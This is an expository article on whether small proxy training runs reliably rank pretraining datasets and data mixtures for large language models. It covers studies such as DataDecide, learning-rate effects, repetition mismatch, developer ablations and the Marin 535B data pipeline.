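A proxy run is useful only if the dataset that is better for a small model is also better for a large one. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) calls this assumption rank preservation. It can fail because a large model can learn from text that a small one lacks the capacity to handle, as Mohri and colleagues found with unfiltered web pages. The best training settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each update to the parameters), may also differ between datasets, so using the same settings for all of them can make the worse dataset look better. Small models also do little better than guessing on many benchmarks, so their results are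 partly due to chance.

### How often the winner changes

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often experiments with small models lead to the right choice of dataset. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, with three random seeds. The datasets included C4, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, along with versions with different filters or mixes of sources. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter.

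The 25 datasets form 300 pairs. The researchers defined the better dataset in each pair as the one that gave 1-billion-parameter models the higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. Results from 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the better dataset in about 80 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Training each small model takes about 2 percent of the compute needed for a 1-billion-parameter model.

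Many of the roughly 60 wrong choices were probably between nearly equal datasets, where picking the worse one makes little difference. But a developer who has already rejected the bad options is often choosing between such datasets, so accuracy on those decisions may be well below 80 percent.

Random variation makes it hard to choose between similarly good datasets, even at full size. For some datasets, the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on a single test varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. At 2 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2 × √2 = 2.8 points. If one dataset is truly better by 1 point and the variation is normally distributed, comparing one run of each will favor the wrong one 36 percent of the time. Using three runs of each would reduce this to 27 percent, and averaging over many tests also helps.

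The choice of test matters as well. ARC Easy gave reliable decisions with about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute, while decisions based on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were hardly better than guessing until the models were nearly full size. For small models, it often helped to measure the probability they gave to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. On two programming tests, this raised the share of right decisions from near chance to 80 percent, because small models that never write a working program can still differ in the probability they give to the correct one. The same change did not help on two mathematics tests.

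Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to results from several small model sizes and extrapolating to the target size. None was more accurate at identifying the better dataset than ranking the datasets at one small size with the same compute. A fitted curve can in principle predict that one dataset will overtake another, which a ranking at a single size cannot, but the default method's forecasts of accuracy were off by 3.1 points on average, enough to reverse the order of two datasets that differ by 2 points.

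*DataDecide* tested predictions from 150-million-parameter models to 1-billion-parameter models, a fiftyfold increase in compute. The larger models are still only the size of a typical proxy model, and Llama 3 405B took about 54,000 times as much compute as they did.

### Learning rates that reverse a result

*DataDecide* used the same training settings for every dataset at a given model size. This seems fair, but Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that it answers the wrong question. Developers tune the settings to the data before a large run, so the best dataset D is the one with the lowest value of

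min over λ of L(D, λ)

where λ stands for the training settings and L for the validation loss.

Small experiments can rank datasets differently depending on the learning rate. In one test, a 125-million-parameter model was trained on DCLM and another on a version of DCLM with stricter removal of repetition. DCLM gave better validation loss and benchmark results at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both at a slightly higher one. The learning rate affected rankings more than batch size, weight decay or training length did.

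A single training step shows how this can happen. With a learning rate η, the step changes the validation loss by about

−η × a + (η²/2) × b

Here a measures how well the update from the training data agrees with the direction that lowers validation loss, and b measures how sharply the loss curves along that update. Suppose dataset A has a = 1.0 and b = 8, and dataset B has a = 0.8 and b = 2 (invented values):

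| Learning rate | Change in loss with A | Change in loss with B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0096 | −0.0079 | A |
| 0.1 | −0.060 | −0.070 | B |

With a small enough step, the second term almost disappears and only *a* matters. Wang and colleagues recommend training proxy models with a learning rate of 10^−5 to 10^−6, instead of the usual value of about 3 × 10^−4. These models learn much less, but they are used only to rank the datasets. For a simple type of model, the researchers proved that a large enough proxy trained with a small learning rate gives the same ranking as an infinitely large model would.

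One study compared small proxy models with target models of up to 1 billion parameters on 23 datasets, tuning the target models separately for each dataset. When the proxies were trained at the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between proxy and target results was below 0.75. With small learning rates, it was above 0.92 for all three types of proxy model. A developer who used the usual proxies and trained full-size models on only their few top-ranked datasets could end up with a validation loss more than 0.25 above the best available.

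The two studies roughly agree on how well proxies with the usual settings predict rankings, since ordering 80 percent of pairs correctly corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.8. They disagree on whether those settings are good enough.

The explanation for the remedy also implies a weakness, because if only a matters, the proxy mainly measures how closely a dataset resembles the validation text. The main tests used validation text from The Pile for both proxies and targets, which would favour such a measure. Rankings on most benchmarks improved too, so this resemblance probably does not fully explain the remedy's success. The experiments also used each document only once, and a model trained with tiny steps may not show the harm from repeating documents many times.

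### Proxy runs and scarce text

Repetition causes a separate problem, because a short proxy run repeats a small, high-quality source fewer times than the full run does. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed FineWeb pages with WikiText, a 117-million-token set of high-quality Wikipedia articles. They looked for the mix that gave the lowest loss on held-out WikiText after 3.74 billion training tokens.

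For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best mix was 85 percent web text and 15 percent WikiText, or about five passes through WikiText. In a run one-sixteenth as long, WikiText alone worked best. Training only on WikiText took two passes through it in the short run, but would take 32 in the full one.

The solution is to shrink the scarce source by the same factor as the training run. If T is the number of training tokens in the full run, h the share from the scarce source and n its size, then a run S times shorter makes

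(T/S × h) / (n/S) = T × h / n

passes through that source, the same number as the full run. The table shows how far the recommended share of web text was from the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Parameters | Error of a short run | Error with matched repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 124 million | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 345 million | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 757 million | 0.75 | 0.05 |
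| 1.17 billion | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Matching made the smallest model's result worse. Its best mix needs about 24 passes, and a sixteenth of WikiText has too little distinct text for it to learn from. A developer can also run two short experiments of different lengths and extend the trend. Without matching, this reduced the error for the largest model from 0.85 to 0.09, but the two runs together used 19 percent as many tokens as the full run, while a single short run used 6 percent.

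The results were similar with medical abstracts in place of WikiText. Each setting had only one run. The measure was loss on the scarce source, so the best mix for general use might differ. Even so, the size of the errors suggests that many proxy runs overstate how much a developer should rely on small, high-quality sources.

Other studies of mixtures disagree on how small a proxy can be. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) found that proxies using less compute chose worse mixtures than those using more, even when total compute was the same. In *MergeMix* (2026), a midtraining mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model beat a hand-tuned mixture when used to train a 16-billion-parameter model. Most proxy runs involve a much larger increase in model size.

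### Data against model design, 2019 to 2025

The same question applies to estimates of how much improvements in data have contributed to AI progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of them. A recipe includes the architecture, optimizer and training settings. The oldest combination was the GPT-2 recipe with OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit. The newest was the OLMo 2 recipe with Ultra-FineWeb, whose text was selected using a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model.

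Researchers compared datasets and model recipes by their average scores on the ten tests that *DataDecide* also used. Training losses would not have been comparable, because each dataset contains different text to predict. At 10^19 FLOPs, newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency, and newer model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. A 12-fold gain means a model trained on the 2019 data would need about 12 times the compute to reach the same score.

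The improvements from the data and from the model recipe were mostly independent. Adding a separate effect for each explained 88 percent of the variance in scores. If the improvements were fully independent, the combined gain would be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44-fold.

By the Chinchilla rule, a budget of 10^19 FLOPs suits a model of about 290 million parameters trained on 5.8 billion tokens. Llama 3 405B used almost four million times as much compute. Patel and Han themselves doubt that the gain from data holds for large models. Like Mohri and colleagues, they suggest that poor text does less harm to larger models. They also note that much research on model design aimed to make large training runs possible, a benefit that experiments with small models don't measure.

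Larger runs could also increase the value of newer data. OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens, so the small runs needed to repeat it little, if at all. A run on trillions of tokens would repeat it hundreds of times. The much greater size of newer datasets would then be an advantage, which the small runs barely test. The ratio of data gains to model gains could therefore move in either direction as compute grows. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data.

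### What developers have measured in larger runs

Developers' reports include a few experiments closer to full size, and one of these, in the Llama 3 report, compares the effect of the same data on a small and a large model. Meta added the training questions of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, to the last phase of pretraining, when the learning rate falls to zero. This improved the 8-billion-parameter model's results by 24.0 percent on GSM8K and 6.4 percent on MATH, but the improvement for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible.

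A developer who tested only the smaller model would have expected a large gain. The result concerns practice questions added at the end of training, so it is weak evidence about web filters, and the large model may have had less room to improve. Still, it is one of the few public cases where a benefit seen in a small model is known to have disappeared in a very large one.

To choose its main data mix, Meta trained several small models on each candidate, predicted how a large model would perform, and then tested the chosen mix on a larger model. The report gives the final mix as 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent other languages. These categories are too broad for anyone else to repeat the comparison.

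*Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) has more detailed results for Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model. Its developers compared data mixtures using 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens. They kept a quarter of the tokens the same and varied how the rest was divided among synthetic text, rewritten web pages and filtered web pages. The table shows how many points each mixture scored above or below the one they chose. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

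| Main sources | Average of eight benchmarks | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of all three | −2.2 | +3.3 |
| Synthetic text | +0.8 | −3.0 |
| Synthetic text and rewritten pages | +0.4 | −3.7 |
| Synthetic text and filtered pages | 0.0 | +6.9 |

The developers accepted a slightly lower average score to keep more factual knowledge. In a larger test, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic text scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA than Microsoft's earlier phi-3-medium, which was also trained on web pages. It scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval, the programming test. When rewritten web pages made up half the data, the gap on TriviaQA shrank to 7.7 points. The lack of web pages was not the only change, since the synthetic text was also newer than phi-3-medium's, but the pattern fits phi's earlier results and the table above.

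Synthetic text supplied 40 percent of the roughly 10 trillion training tokens in the final mix. The developers had only 290 billion distinct synthetic tokens, so the model trained on them 13.8 times. Smaller tests supported this choice. Models scored higher on MMLU after 12 passes through the synthetic text than after 4 passes plus enough fresh web pages to make up the difference. With ordinary web text, returns had begun to fall at four passes. However, MMLU suits synthetic text, and the tests compared repetition with adding web pages, not with adding new synthetic text.

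The report justifies using smaller models by citing a high rank correlation between results at 7 and 14 billion parameters, but gives no figure. It adds that the correlation holds when the data mixtures are different enough. Smaller models are therefore least reliable for choosing between similar mixtures, as in *DataDecide*.

The matched decontamination runs for Olmo 3 and Nvidia's comparison of Nemotron-CC with DCLM also measured effects rather than only describing practice. For *Kimi K2* (2025), a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, the Chinese company Moonshot rephrased knowledge-rich texts up to twice, so that training could repeat a fact without repeating the same wording. *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025) describes better results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. This supports rephrasing as a way to teach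 facts, but SimpleQA does not measure reasoning or writing.

Many other statements in such reports describe what a developer did without measuring its effect. Meta removed every line that appeared more than six times in a group of 30 million documents. This also deleted some good text, and the Llama 3 report mentions "strong improvements" but gives no numbers. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) lists a better filter, better mathematics and code data, new synthetic data and a new mixture. It credits the mixture with a "boost" but gives no figure. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes the efficiency of a 688-billion-parameter Korean model to a smaller but better data mix than its predecessor's. Comparisons with the predecessor or with other companies' models cannot confirm this, because the models differ in more than their data.

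None of these reports compares the finished model with one of the same size trained on uncurated data. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret and little reason to publish failed experiments. The published ablations may therefore overstate how often a change in the data helps.

### Marin's pipeline

Marin, an open project run by the nonprofit Open Athena, publishes its data sources, code and proxy runs. Its largest model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the model was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, finishing on November 5, 2026. At 6 FLOPs per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs.

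Held describes how the team prepared the data:

1. Collect 152 open datasets with 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens.
2. Remove duplicates across the whole collection, and then documents that contain benchmark questions.
3. Assign each document to one of 40 topics and one of five quality levels, which gives 200 buckets.
4. Train just over 1,000 small models, each with different sampling weights for the buckets.
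5. Fit a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the weights, and use it to set the weights for the large run.

Deduplication removed 2.33 billion documents containing 2.13 trillion tokens, or 8 percent of the text. That is far less than pipelines remove from raw crawls, presumably because the makers of the 152 datasets had already removed many copies. Some of the copies removed at this stage came from combining the datasets, many of which start from the same crawls.

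The team set the quality levels separately for code, prose and mathematics, so a program can get a high rating without resembling good prose. Keeping some of the lower levels prepares the model for messy text and reduces repetition. Cleaning left about 23.1 trillion tokens. If the team had kept only the better half, a run of 18 trillion tokens would have had to go through it about one and a half times.

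With 200 buckets, 1,000 proxy runs give the regression only about five results per weight. There are also 19,900 possible pairs of buckets, and two buckets may be worth more or less together than apart. A thousand runs cannot measure that many interactions, so the regression relies on most of them being small or following a simple pattern. Zhou and colleagues' result also implies that the proxy runs will make repeating a small, good bucket look safer than it is unless the runs shrink each bucket in proportion.

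*Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports scaling laws that predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2 percent. A model with 129 billion parameters came within 1 percent of the loss forecast that the Marin team had published in advance. These results are good evidence that a developer can predict how a chosen recipe will behave at scale, but they don't show that the recipe was the best one. Comparing data mixes this way would require a series of runs on each mix, which would take a great deal of compute for a thousand candidates.

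The finished model is not enough to settle the question either, because the data mix changed during training. Dial's chart of the training loss marks an update to the mix and, later, a second phase with another mix. The data also changed during the training of an earlier 8-billion-parameter model. Marin writes that its training phases "were not planned in advance" and depended on timelines and on which datasets became available. Anyone can use the published proxy runs to check whether a different regression would have chosen other weights, but finding out which weights produce the better large model would take a second large run.
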